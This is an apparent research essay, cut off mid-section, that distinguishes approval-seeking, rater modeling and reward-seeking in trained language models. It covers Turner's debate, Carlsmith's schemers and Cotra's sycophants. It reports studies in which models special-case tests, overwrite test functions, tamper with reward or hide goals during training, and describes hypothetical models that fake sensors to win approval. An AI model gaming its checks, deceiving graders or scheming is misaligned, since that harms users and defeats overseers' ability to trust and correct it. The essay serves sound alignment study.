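# Approval-seeking, rater modeling and reward-seeking as distinct learned targets in language models

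## Pleasing an evaluator, predicting an evaluator and pursuing reward

Developers train large language models in stages, and in the later stages an evaluator judges what the model writes. The evaluator may be a person who compares two answers, a second model that imitates such a person's choices, or a test suite that runs the model's code. A human evaluator is called a rater, and an automated one is called a grader.

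A model trained on an evaluator's judgments could learn three different things. Approval-seeking is a disposition to produce whatever the evaluator at hand will like. Rater modeling is the capability to predict what an evaluator will approve, whether or not the model acts on the prediction. Reward-seeking is when the model lets its beliefs about what earns reward decide its behavior, even against the wishes of its users or developers.

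A model that tries to please its user, one that predicts its rater and one that pursues reward all give the same answer when the user, rater and grader favor the same one. Observers therefore confuse them easily, and researchers disagree about whether one tends to grow into another. This confusion is a problem for testing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that a reward-seeker may score highly on the tests developers use to look for bad behavior, because those tests have graders too.

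### How judgment enters training

Training starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token in a vast body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush. Because it is continuing a document, it then drifts on to the governor of Florida, John McCain's Senate seat, an executive order about social services and the place of 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. Developers next run the same next-token training on example questions with good answers, after which the model replies as an assistant would. The original text also contains a lot of flattery, exam coaching and writing about how companies train language models, so the model presumably reaches the later stages with some knowledge of evaluators.

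Preference training comes next and targets qualities that nobody can write down as a rule. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI set out the standard recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which gives six pairwise comparisons for four answers and 36 for nine.

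The comparisons train a reward model, which is a language model with its final layer replaced so that it outputs a single score r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y. The fit relies on the assumption that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores.

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

If the two scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training lowers the loss −log P(chosen ≻ rejected) for each comparison. The loss is 0.69 at equal scores, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two, so confident mistakes produce the large corrections. Adding ten points to every score would change neither the probabilities nor the loss, because both depend only on score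 differences.

Reward models predict raters' choices imperfectly. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, they predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of raters left out of training 69.6% of the time. Both figures are close to the rate at which the raters agreed with one another, about 73%.

In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model toward higher scores. A penalty for straying from the starting model limits how far it can exploit flaws in the reward model, which only stands in for the raters, who in turn stand in for the users. Customers wrote most of the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that what a user meant could differ from what a contractor took the user to mean. The contractors' priorities also changed with their instructions.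 They put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. What the raters like therefore differs slightly from what the user likes, even before any automated check is added.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning scores outputs with automatic checks instead of human judgments. Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a Python function fib(n) returning the nth Fibonacci number. A script runs the model's function and checks that fib(0) is 0, fib(1) is 1 and fib(10) is 55. If all three match, the reward is 1; otherwise it is 0. The script doesn't test any other input, so a lookup table containing those three values would also receive a reward of 1. For mathematics, a script extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. Lambert's group coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable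 rewards" for this method in the fall of 2024, and it became the core of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. Some setups give partial credit or add a reward model's score to the test result.

Both kinds of training can use the same basic update, the policy gradient. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model, with parameters θ, gives answer y to prompt x, and R(x, y) for the reward. The quantity to increase is the expected reward J, which is the sum over all possible answers of π(y | x) R(x, y). Nobody can list all possible answers. But the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, and this turns the gradient of the sum into an average over answers that the model itself samples:

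$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The factor on the right is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled answer more likely. The factor on the left sets whether to move along or against that direction, and how far. Each sampled answer therefore becomes more or less likely in proportion to how far its reward is above or below a baseline b, often the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. Subtracting the baseline reduces the noise in the update without changing its average.

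Suppose a model writes four answers to one prompt and two of them pass the tests. A passing answer gets reward 1 and the other three average 1/3, so its weight is +2/3. A failing answer gets reward 0 and the other three average 2/3, so its weight is −2/3. If all four had passed, every weight would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that prompt. In the simpler algorithms, the same weight applies to every token of an answer, including tokens that had no effect on the result.

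Reward is a number inside this calculation, and the model does not normally see it. In the setup of Ouyang and colleagues, the model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and the episode ends. The score never enters the model's input and affects the model only through a small change in its parameters. A model can therefore produce a very large number of rewarded answers without forming any notion of reward. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training, similarly notes that reinforcement learning makes high-reward actions more likely but leaves open what objectives, if any, this creates in the model.

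A model that pursues reward must have learned about it from something other than the score. It could have learned this from its training text, a test file in its working folder, or the wording of the task. In longer programming tasks, a model may run tests and read the results, which brings it close to seeing the reward, but it still does not see the number used in the update.

### A disposition, a capability and an aim

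Researchers can test for approval-seeking by varying the evaluator's taste while keeping the facts and the task fixed. If a model praises an essay to a reader who says they love it and criticizes the same essay to a reader who says they hate it, its verdict depends on the readers' tastes. If it gives both readers the same verdict even though it can tell what each wants to hear, it isn't seeking approval, at least for essays.

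Researchers can test for rater modeling by showing a model pairs of answers that raters have already compared and asking which one won. Accuracy well above half is evidence of the capability, and the ceiling is the rate at which raters agree with one another. It is harder to show that a model lacks the capability, because one that forecasts at chance when asked in plain words might still do well after a little training. Failure that persists through a serious attempt to train the skill is stronger evidence of absence. The reward model is the purest case of the capability, since it only predicts raters' choices and has no user to please or reward of its own to gain.

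A reward-seeking model follows its beliefs about reward when they conflict with what users or developers want. Højmark and colleagues describe a small, clear example. They asked a model checkpoint from late in reinforcement learning to generate a random odd number. The prompt also contained what looked like stray metadata, in which a "grader" rewarded even outputs. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. A model is not reward-seeking if its behavior stays the same when its beliefs about the grader reverse. This test requires the model to actually believe the new information, and capable models can be suspicious of claims that someone has placed in their prompt.

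A model that reasons about its grader is not necessarily trying to score well. It might think at length about how the grader will score it, then ignore the conclusion in favor of something else it values, or even act against it. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can also act on beliefs about its grader without spelling them out.

The odd-number case also helps show that none of the three entails another. The model displeased the only person who had asked it for something, so it was not seeking that person's approval. Its answer also required no skill at predicting real graders, since the belief it acted on could have been false. A chatbot that flatters a customer long after training need not have any belief about reward. It can also be bad at predicting what a particular person likes, because agreement and praise please many people, though not those who dislike flattery. Approval-seeking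 still depends somewhat on prediction, since a model cannot adapt to tastes it knows nothing about, but a rough idea of them is enough.

Pleasing an evaluator and pursuing reward are the same in one case, when the only evaluator is a test suite and the model knows that the suite sets the reward. They differ when the model believes that its reward comes from a different evaluator than the one in front of it.

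### Reward for its own sake, or for something else

A model can aim at reward from two quite different motives. Carlsmith draws this distinction for training-gaming, in which a model understands its training process and explicitly aims to do well according to some part of the process that assigns reward. Carlsmith compares such a model to an engineer at a widget company who works for good performance reviews and cares about good widgets only so far as the reviews reflect them.

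Terminal reward-seeking is the pursuit of reward for its own sake, as with an employee who simply values good reviews. Instrumental reward-seeking treats reward as a means to something else, as with an employee who wants good reviews because they lead to a raise. A model's further goal could be harmless or odd; Carlsmith imagines a model that wants its designers to get raises. Carlsmith is most concerned about models that seek power. Training changes the parameters of a model that gets low reward, which may change its goals, so a model that wants to keep its goals has a reason to score well now and act on them later. Carlsmith uses the term "schemers" for models that perform well in training in order to gain power for themselves or for other AI systems. In 2023, Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 25% that standard training methods would produce a schemer, given a model that is goal-directed,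 aware of its situation and somewhat more capable than humans.

A terminal reward-seeker in Carlsmith's sense cares about reward within the current episode, while scheming requires a goal that extends beyond it. An episode here ends roughly at the point after which training does not penalize a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. That point is not always obvious, and Carlsmith warns that what engineers call an episode, such as one conversation with a user, may not match the period over which training puts pressure on the model.

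Terminal reward-seekers may also differ in what they seek. To assign reward, some process records the behavior, an evaluator judges the record, a computer stores the resulting number and an optimizer uses it. A good-looking record, a favorable evaluation and a high stored number go together during training, but a model might care about any one of them, and these goals would lead to different behavior outside training.

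Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking more loosely than Carlsmith does. They count a model as reward-seeking if it conditions its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards, and they deliberately leave out the motive. This makes the property easier to measure, but the definition does not distinguish a model that likes high scores from one that is waiting for a chance to pursue another goal.

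### Behaviors with more than one cause

The terms "sycophancy" and "reward hacking" describe observable behavior without specifying its cause. Sycophancy is favoring agreement or flattery over accuracy, and reward hacking is getting a high score by an unintended route.

A model that endorses a user's false claim about history might be seeking approval, or it might be seeking reward if it believes that raters reward agreement. It might also be making an honest mistake, because it has no better information and treats the user's confidence as evidence. Or it might be continuing the conversation the way similar ones go in its training text, where people often agree with one another. Whether preference training causes sycophancy is a separate question that only experiments can answer.

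Reward hacking is likewise distinct from reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that has learned to attach a "skip this test" marker to difficult tests, which it may do from narrow habit, without ever reasoning about the reward process. A reward-seeker facing a well-built grader, on the other hand, may never hack anything, because honest work is the surest way to get a high score. Højmark and colleagues do expect reward hacking and reward-seeking to occur together when the hacks are sophisticated and carry over to new situations.

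Models can also earn a lot of reward while pursuing something else and never considering the reward process. In Carlsmith's example, a model gets reward for collecting gold coins. It might learn to want gold coins, which is exactly what the reward process rewards. Or it might learn to want gold things in general, which earns just as much reward while coins are the only gold things around, but leads the model to pursue the wrong objects once gold cupcakes are easier to reach.

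### One coding task, four models

To illustrate these differences, suppose a user wants a Python function that counts the working days between two dates, both included. The developer wants the function to be correct for any pair of dates and to exclude weekends and public holidays. Four models attempt it: an approval-seeker, a model that can predict scores but ignores them, a reward-seeker and a model that follows the developer's intent.

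In the easy version, the user suggests stepping through the dates one at a time and checking each against a calendar. Raters like confident explanations, and confidence is justified here. The test suite contains dozens of date ranges, several of which include holidays. All four models write nearly the same function and describe it with similar confidence, so nobody could tell the models apart from the results.

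Now the evaluators' criteria diverge. The user insists on a shortcut, which is to multiply the number of days by 5/7 and round. Raters still like a confident explanation, correct or not. The test suite, which alone sets the reward for this task, has been reduced to two date ranges, neither containing a holiday. The first runs from Monday to Friday, where the right answer is 5, and the second runs from Monday to the Friday of the following week, where it is 10. The shortcut gives 4 and 9, so it fails both tests.

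| Model | Code it writes | What it tells the user |
|---|---|---|
| Approval-seeker | The 5/7 shortcut | That the shortcut is sound, with great assurance |
| Predicts scores, ignores them | A loop that skips weekends and forgets holidays, out of habit | A plain description of the loop |
| Reward-seeker | Anything that returns 5 and 10 for the two tested ranges | Whatever it believes will cost no reward |
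| Follows the developer's intent | A loop that skips weekends and holidays | That the shortcut miscounts, and which holiday calendar the code assumes |

If asked, the model in the second row could predict that the user would be happier with the shortcut, that raters would mark down a hesitant explanation and that a weekday loop would pass the tests. These predictions don't affect its code. The ability to make them doesn't by itself lead a model to act on them, and this model's code comes from a habit of writing the loop that most programmers would write first.

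The reward-seeker may well write the same loop, since no test contains a holiday. It may also just return 5 for one range and 10 for the other, or write the full function if that takes no extra effort. It differs from the others in which beliefs would change its output. If it came to believe that hidden tests include Christmas week, it would account for holidays, while the model that writes the loop out of habit would not change its answer. If it came to believe that the user's rating sets the reward, it would offer the 5/7 shortcut with compliments, as the approval-seeker did. Researchers use this difference to separate the targets by altering a model's beliefs about its grader.

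The approval-seeker's answer earns 0 on these two tests, so the policy gradient makes the shortcut less likely. The other three answers all earn 1, and the update strengthens each of them equally, whatever produced it, so training on these tests would not separate those three. At this point, it also would not matter whether the reward-seeker was terminal or instrumental.

A different pair of tests would make things worse. The first could cover a full week, Monday to Sunday, with an expected answer of 5. The second could cover the Monday to Friday before Easter 2026 in Britain, where Good Friday is a public holiday, so the expected answer is 4. The shortcut gives exactly 5 for the first range and 3.57, which rounds to 4, for the second. It is still the wrong function, but the user and raters favor it and it now passes both tests. The approval-seeker writes it, and the reward-seeker has no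 reason not to. The ordinary weekday loop is right far more often, but it returns 5 for the holiday week and gets no reward.

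## The view that reinforcement strengthens only the thoughts a model already has

When three of the four working-days answers pass the tests, the update makes those three more likely. It also affects the reasoning that led to each answer, which was different in each case. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to the rewarded action, so a model can come to aim at reward only if it already has thoughts about reward and reward follows them.

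Turner was arguing against the common assumption that a capable agent trained with reinforcement learning will want reward. Many people conclude this from textbooks, which describe reinforcement learning as learning to act so as to maximize a numerical reward. Turner, who has a PhD in reinforcement learning theory, admits to having believed it too.

### How an agent could come to want reward

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. Getting a lot of reward is not enough. The definition depends only on choices, so it would also cover an agent that wants reward as a means to something else. Turner defends a narrower claim, that training will not produce agents that value reward for its own sake and above everything else.

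The main example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and a process called credit assignment identifies the thoughts and decisions that led to it and makes them more likely in similar situations. Those thoughts were probably about the friends, the nearby shop and the wallet. None of them concerned reward, so the person becomes more inclined to go out for pizza, but not to seek reward itself.

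If the person had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, credit assignment would strengthen that thought, and the person would act for the sake of reward a little more often. Turner considers this the most direct route to a reward optimizer, since the agent already makes some decisions because of reward and training would make it do so more often. Even then, the person would also have been thinking about the shop and the food, so those thoughts would grow stronger too.

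Turner then applies the same reasoning to a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. Turner calls reward the "cognition-updater" to avoid the pleasant associations of the word "reward". The robot is mostly processing the trash in front of it, so the button strengthens routines for spotting and grabbing trash. Later the robot learns that the button changes its own future behavior. If it pressed the button itself, it would only become more likely to press it again, and nothing in its training has taught it to want that.

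One objection is that an early robot might happen to think "putting this away will bring reward", and training would then strengthen that thought. Turner replies that if the room is blue, the robot might equally think "putting this away will make the wall blue", and nobody expects training to produce a robot obsessed with blue walls. Another objection is that training selects for agents that get high reward. But evolution selected for genetic fitness, which people do not generally pursue. Selection for reward also favors everything that reliably accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, an agent that likes red objects does as well as one that likes reward.

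Some theorems guarantee that an algorithm will reach the reward-maximizing policy. Turner points out that if such a guarantee held for people, they would cross the world to take cocaine, because the high reward there would eventually spread back through every earlier decision. People don't do this because they never try most of their options. Real agents don't explore everything either, so the theorems do not apply to them.

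Turner later restricted the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the agent does not learn a model of the world to plan with. These include PPO, which Ouyang and colleagues used for RLHF.

Within months, Turner also corrected the central claim of the essay's first version, conceding that reward does not always strengthen the computations that came before it. The policy gradient changes the parameters in whatever way most directly makes the sampled answer more likely, and that change need not involve the computation that produced the answer. Turner still expects that it often will, because a network learns most easily by using concepts it already has, just as an animal that already runs from wolves can quickly learn to run from bears.

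### Rewarding the right answer after the wrong thoughts

Turner later helped test a version of this idea in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025). They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the visible test cases was wrong, so the model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the bad one. They also told the model to pass the tests at any cost. It wrote a special case in 28% of its answers.

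They then discarded those answers. They drew ten answers per problem, kept honest ones, filtered again, and checked many of the remaining 146 by hand. They finetuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest answers without the instruction that had encouraged cheating. On new problems of the same kind, the finetuned model cheated significantly more often than the original. When they kept the instruction during training, cheating fell.

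Although the answers were honest, half of the reasoning traces written with them mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of them was wrong. Training made the model reason about tests more often, and this reasoning sometimes led to cheating. The same data raised cheating in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot. In every model, dropping the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it.

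This supports Turner's picture, with two reservations. The researchers used supervised finetuning on filtered answers, so no reward was involved, and the training text included the suspicious reasoning. One commenter on the post distinguished the claim that training strengthens the reasoning written in an answer from the claim that it strengthens the hidden computation behind the answer. The experiment bears mostly on written reasoning. Training on the code alone would have helped to separate the two, and Azarbal agreed that it would be valuable.

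### Why reward was supposed to come too late

Some people seem to care about reward for its own sake, and Turner did not rule this out for AI. In 2022 he expected reward to be a secondary and fairly weak value, because thoughts about reward would come late. A new agent knows nothing about its training. It first learns about the things in its tasks, such as trash or mazes, and only much later could it learn that a reward process exists. By then its main goals are in place, and they would be hard to replace. A robot that wants the trash put away has a reason not to press the reward button if it understands that doing so would make it want the button pressed.

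Turner held this view weakly and noted one consideration against it. If training covers many kinds of task, it could strengthen thoughts about reward on all of them, but it would strengthen a maze-solving routine only on mazes. Turner also briefly acknowledged not having analyzed how starting from a pretrained language model would change the agent's initial computations.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was skeptical in the comments. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to bring reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so training should favor reward-seeking. The agent could learn to want to complete the task instead only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which it rarely does. Another researcher, Steve Byrnes, replied that an agent's wants may settle before then. In the first few examples,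 reward and task completion go together, so the agent may come to want either or both. If it comes to want task completion and then becomes smart enough to understand its situation, it may avoid experiences that would change what it wants.

Turner's later post, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, withdrew the argument about timing. The argument may still fit people, who come to value friends and hobbies long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But a language model reads about reward, graders and reward-seeking AI before reinforcement learning begins. Turner had been picturing an embodied agent that starts out ignorant, and had not appreciated that language models are already "literate" when reinforcement learning begins. By the logic of the original essay, if thoughts about reward can occur at the start of reinforcement learning, reward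 can strengthen them from then on.

Turner also worries that a model may try to get reward because it has read many times that smart AIs always do and has come to think of itself as a smart AI.

### Documents about reward hacking

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that tested whether training a model on documents about reward hacking can make it reward hack. The experiment used synthetic document finetuning, which means training a model on invented articles that treat some claim as true. One set of documents described Claude, Anthropic's model, as aiming to maximize reward and always reward hacking when it can. The other described Claude as following the user's intent and never reward hacking. Neither set contained an example of reward hacking for the model to copy.

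The two sets of documents contained the same kind of short synthetic text and used words about reward hacking and machine learning at similar rates, so any difference between the resulting models should come from what the documents asserted. The sets differed in size, at about 150 million and 92 million tokens, but most of the change appeared within the first 59 million tokens.

The researchers trained several base models of different sizes on each set, then gave them office-style tasks with an incentive to cut corners, such as writing a glowing "technical" review of a phone. The models could think in a scratchpad and were told that nobody monitored it. Another model judged whether each response was a reward hack and whether the scratchpad contained reasoning about maximizing reward.

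| Share of responses | Before | After "always hacks" documents | After "never hacks" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Largest model, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Haiku is a small model in the Claude family. The pattern had exceptions. The second-largest model did not hack more after the first set of documents, and the smallest did not hack less after the second. Reward-seeking reasoning followed a more regular pattern and grew more in larger models.

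The right-hand column shows that the "never hacks" documents made the largest model reason about reward four times as often but hack less. Some of those documents stated that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward, so a model could learn from them to care about reward and to believe that honest work earns it.

Hu and colleagues then gave Haiku a minimal round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct formatting. The effects spread beyond the office tasks. The model trained on "always hacks" documents agreed more with users' political views, a form of sycophancy, even though the facts behind the documents did not mention politics. In 0.09% of cases, it also tried to overwrite the function that tested its code, compared with 0.02% for the model that had read no synthetic documents. It was the only model that succeeded, in 0.03% of cases.

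More realistic later training removed most of this, whether it was supervised training on example conversations or reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. Test overwriting fell to zero or close to it. Deception in the office tasks returned to normal, except that deceptive reasoning rose from 0.1% to 1.5% under one variant. Small increases in reward hacking remained, some of them possibly noise, and reward-seeking reasoning mostly stayed less than one percentage point above the baseline. More of these effects remained after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. The researchers think this is because reinforcement learning works on samples the model writes itself, while supervised training uses examples from outside, an explanation that fits Turner's argument well.

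A follow-up experiment fits this view even better. The team took models that had gone through supervised training for helpfulness only, after which all of them showed little reward-seeking reasoning. They then trained the models with a grader that accepted both honest solutions and hacks. All of the models began to hack more, but those that had earlier read the "always hacks" documents also reasoned about reward much more than the others. This suggests that supervised training had not fully removed their disposition to reason about reward, and that reinforcement learning strengthened what remained.

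The researchers present all of this as preliminary. They used a very large amount of text on one subject and put it at the end of pretraining, which made the claims far more prominent than they would be in ordinary web text. Training on the documents also made the models somewhat less capable.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to the natural case by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They tested the models with questions that offered a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action, on subjects including deception, power-seeking and sycophancy. A model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and one trained on text with most discussion of AI removed chose it 31% of the time. When about 1% of the training text was invented documents about misbehaving AIs, the rate was 51%. When the invented documents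 were about well-behaved AIs instead, it was 9%.

The documents about well-behaved AIs also helped on questions that none of them had covered, cutting misaligned choices from 40% to 6%. The documents about misbehaving AIs made no difference on those questions. Later training, which included a form of preference training, weakened the effects, but the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs still did better than the ordinary model. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, it chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on extra text about misbehaving AIs also ended up better than the ordinary one. So an early tendency does not always survive later training, and bad examples may even make a behavior easier to train away. The study did not measure reward-seeking itself.

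In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested the effect of reinforcement learning soon after training on such documents. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. They then ran reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and a prompt that hinted at possible hacks. The model trained on the documents learned to hack faster and more reliably, and nearly every run was hacking within 10 to 15 training steps. Jose and Stastny attribute this to both the factual knowledge in the documents and their approving tone.

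After reading documents that approved of reward hacking, the model said it was acceptable, even when a hostile questioner argued with it. But after it learned to hack, it scored worse on tests of general misbehavior than models that learned to hack without the documents (0.37 to 0.55 across runs, against 0.25 to 0.36). Documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances did steer the model toward those stances once it hacked. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add new associations but do not easily override one the model already has, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

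### What this leaves for preference training to do

Applied to the three targets, Turner's revised argument implies that if a model already has the concept of an evaluator from text prediction, preference training would teach it at most the habit of using that concept. Turner does not draw this conclusion in these terms.

If the answer that the reward model scores highest came from a computation that took into account what the reader hoped to hear, the update probably strengthens that computation as well as the answer itself. After many such updates, the model would more readily take into account what it predicts the reader hopes to hear. This would make it more approval-seeking without necessarily making it better at predicting raters.

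On this account, a habit of thinking about the user and a habit of thinking about the grader would also grow separately, each when it occurs and is followed by reward. Preference training could strengthen the first without affecting the second. Outcome-based reinforcement learning could then strengthen thoughts about the grader that came from the training text, with no help from preference training. The two habits would be connected only if they shared some mechanisms inside the model, and Turner's argument gives no particular reason to expect this or to rule it out.

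This possibility has not been firmly established. Hu and colleagues showed that text can change how often a model reasons about reward, but their documents asserted what Claude itself wants. A model could know what a grader is and never apply the idea to its own situation.

### Hacking the test and pursuing the signal

Some readers took the many later cases of language models cheating on coding tests as proof that Turner was wrong. Turner replies that the term "reward hacking" covers two behaviors. In one, the model tries to raise the reward signal itself, for example by rewriting the reward function to always return the largest possible number. In the other, called specification gaming, it satisfies the stated task in an unintended way, such as by hardcoding a test's expected outputs. The 2022 essay was about the first, and Turner says that nearly everything observed so far is the second.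 An Anthropic experiment that tried to lead a model step by step toward rewriting its own reward function succeeded in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

When a model writes "to get higher reward, I should do X", it may want reward itself, or want reward for some further purpose. It may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating the way AIs talk in its training text. Turner says that researchers do not yet have a reliable way to tell these possibilities apart.

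Turner still holds that reward is not by definition an agent's goal, that reward functions in realistic settings do not represent goals, and that systems trained with reinforcement learning will not primarily pursue the reward signal. The last claim is a forecast, and Turner published a test for it. The forecast fails if a published result shows a system that, given a clear choice between getting more reward without completing the task and completing the task without getting more reward, chooses the reward in more than 70% of cases across diverse tasks. The behavior must come from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or finetuning on examples of doing so. The system must also try to influence the reward signal by tampering with the reward function, changing stored values or deceiving the process that assigns reward.

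That last requirement makes the test stricter than the 2022 definition. The checkpoint that OpenAI asked for an odd number abandoned the user's task to give the answer it believed the grader rewarded, the kind of choice Turner described in the pizza example. But it did not tamper with the reward signal, so even a consistent pattern of such answers might not count against the forecast. "Deceiving" the process that assigns reward is a loose phrase, though, and a model that writes answers to fool a grader could arguably fit it.

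Turner also forecast that, if the first forecast fails, any system that does pursue reward will have learned to do so from stereotypes about AI, and that reinforcement learning alone would not have been enough. Reproducing the behavior in a model that had never read about AI training would refute this. Tice and colleagues came fairly close to building such a model, although their filter left basic knowledge of AI in place. Each of their training runs took about 20,000 H100-hours, so the experiment looks feasible at that scale.

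The evidence from reinforcement learning so far is mixed. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that a model learned a wide range of hacks and a "light drive" to use them over honest attempts. The model sometimes found new hacks in unfamiliar environments, but it did not develop a general disposition, and it generalized little beyond seeking success where success was fairly easy to get.

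Commenters on Turner's later post disagreed about how much the distinction matters. One thought that OpenAI's o3 really does want to "solve the task" in some coding contexts, but that "the task" is closer to the reward than to what people intended. This commenter thought such a model probably would not short-circuit its reward if it could, but might still become dangerous as it grew more capable. Another doubted that anyone should plan differently for a model that wants the literal reward number, since a model in use will usually have no reward signal to overwrite. A third replied that plans would change a lot, because developers would have to concentrate on protecting the reward function, and models that keep learning while in use might well have a reward signal to attack.

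### Gwern's objection

The pseudonymous writer Gwern has made the most persistent objection to Turner's essay. Gwern says that its argument applies only to a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents, which includes neither people nor language models. People build models of the world and plan with them. Language models pick up the same kind of planning because they learn to imitate people by predicting an enormous amount of human-written text. In Gwern's view, such agents do optimize reward if they are smart and knowledgeable enough, and this is why Claude reward hacks.

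Gwern also argues that the essay's claim fails even when restricted to policy gradients, because a simple training algorithm can produce an agent much more sophisticated than the algorithm. In one example, an agent chooses between two levers, one giving a reward of 1 and the other 0. Gwern first considers a network that receives no input and only picks a lever. It learns to pull the left lever because that one gives the reward. If the reward then moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling left and needs a lot more training to change. As Turner would predict, reward is not its target.

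Suppose a second network is trained with the same algorithm, but it has a memory and receives the history of its rewards, and the payout moves from time to time. When the payout moves, this network pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times, gets nothing, and switches. Its parameters are frozen, so it switches without any further training. It has learned to track which lever gives reward and pull it. If the payout moved every 100 pulls, the first network with its parameters frozen would earn about 100 points in 200 pulls, and the second about 190. The training algorithm therefore favors a network that behaves as if it had concepts of a lever and a reward, although the algorithm itself has neither concept.

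Turner replied that Gwern had misunderstood the essay, which analyzed only the model-free case, though Turner thinks its lesson applies more widely. Turner accepts that a system optimizes reward if most of its power comes from an explicit search for actions with the highest reward. Gwern had cited the search in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as an example of reward optimization. AlphaZero combines search with trained networks, and Turner does not think the system as a whole optimizes reward. Others objected that people are a poor example of reward optimizers. One commenter accepted that people optimize reward in some qualified sense, but said they would refuse to leave their family for a machine that provides endless pleasant experiences.

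In Gwern's view, whether a trained agent pursues reward depends on the environment, the data, the amount of training and what the network can represent, and even a planning algorithm can produce an agent that does not optimize reward. Turner accepts that reward can become an agent's target. They disagree about how often this happens, and especially about whether a language model resembles the second network.

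Gwern's example does not fully carry over to language models. The second network receives its past rewards as input, while a language model comes close to that only when it can run tests and read the results. It also matters that the rewards in Gwern's example change. A network facing one lever that always gives a reward gains nothing from tracking reward, since a fixed habit does just as well. By the same reasoning, a language model trained against a single stable grader could get by on habits, while one trained on thousands of tasks with different graders would gain more from working out what each grader checks.

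## The view that learning to please widens into seeking reward

Preference training also covers a wide range of tasks. Raters reward polite refusals, correct proofs, short poems and patient explanations of tax forms, which have little in common except that raters liked them. The model could learn a separate habit for each kind of task, or it could learn a single rule of producing whatever the evaluator will mark highly. That rule covers every task, and it still works when a test suite replaces the rater. On this view, a model that pursues reward on coding tasks is following the same rule it learned from pleasing people.

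### Saints, sycophants and schemers

The idea owes much to Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, who asked in a 2021 blog post why a model that performs well in training might still be dangerous. Cotra compares the developer to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can judge candidates only by how they behave in a trial. Candidates may be saints, who want what is best for the child; sycophants, who do whatever makes the child happy for now; or schemers, who want the company for their own purposes. Any of them can pass the trial, just as very different models can score well in training.

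Cotra's sycophants will do serious harm to win approval. A model that earns approval when its clients make money might put their savings into Ponzi schemes because the reported returns look excellent. A biotechnology model that earns approval for fast cures might secretly release a pathogen it already knows how to treat. Such models might even tamper with the cameras and sensors that people use to check on them.

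"Sycophancy" now usually means something milder than it does in Cotra's example. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses it for agreeing with users even when they are wrong. Cotra's financial adviser doesn't have to agree with anyone. It seeks approval and models its evaluators well enough to fool them. As long as their approval sets its reward, it behaves just like a terminal reward-seeker. If an automated audit began to set the reward while clients continued to give praise, a model that wanted people's approval would keep trying to please the clients, while one that wanted reward would try to satisfy the audit.

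The schemers that Cotra and Carlsmith describe seek reward only as a means to other goals. Cotra's example is a model that designs drugs but has come to care about discovering physics and chemistry, and hides this during training. Its reward-seeking doesn't grow out of a wish to please, so it falls outside the view that pleasing widens into reward-seeking, which is about sycophants.

### The training game

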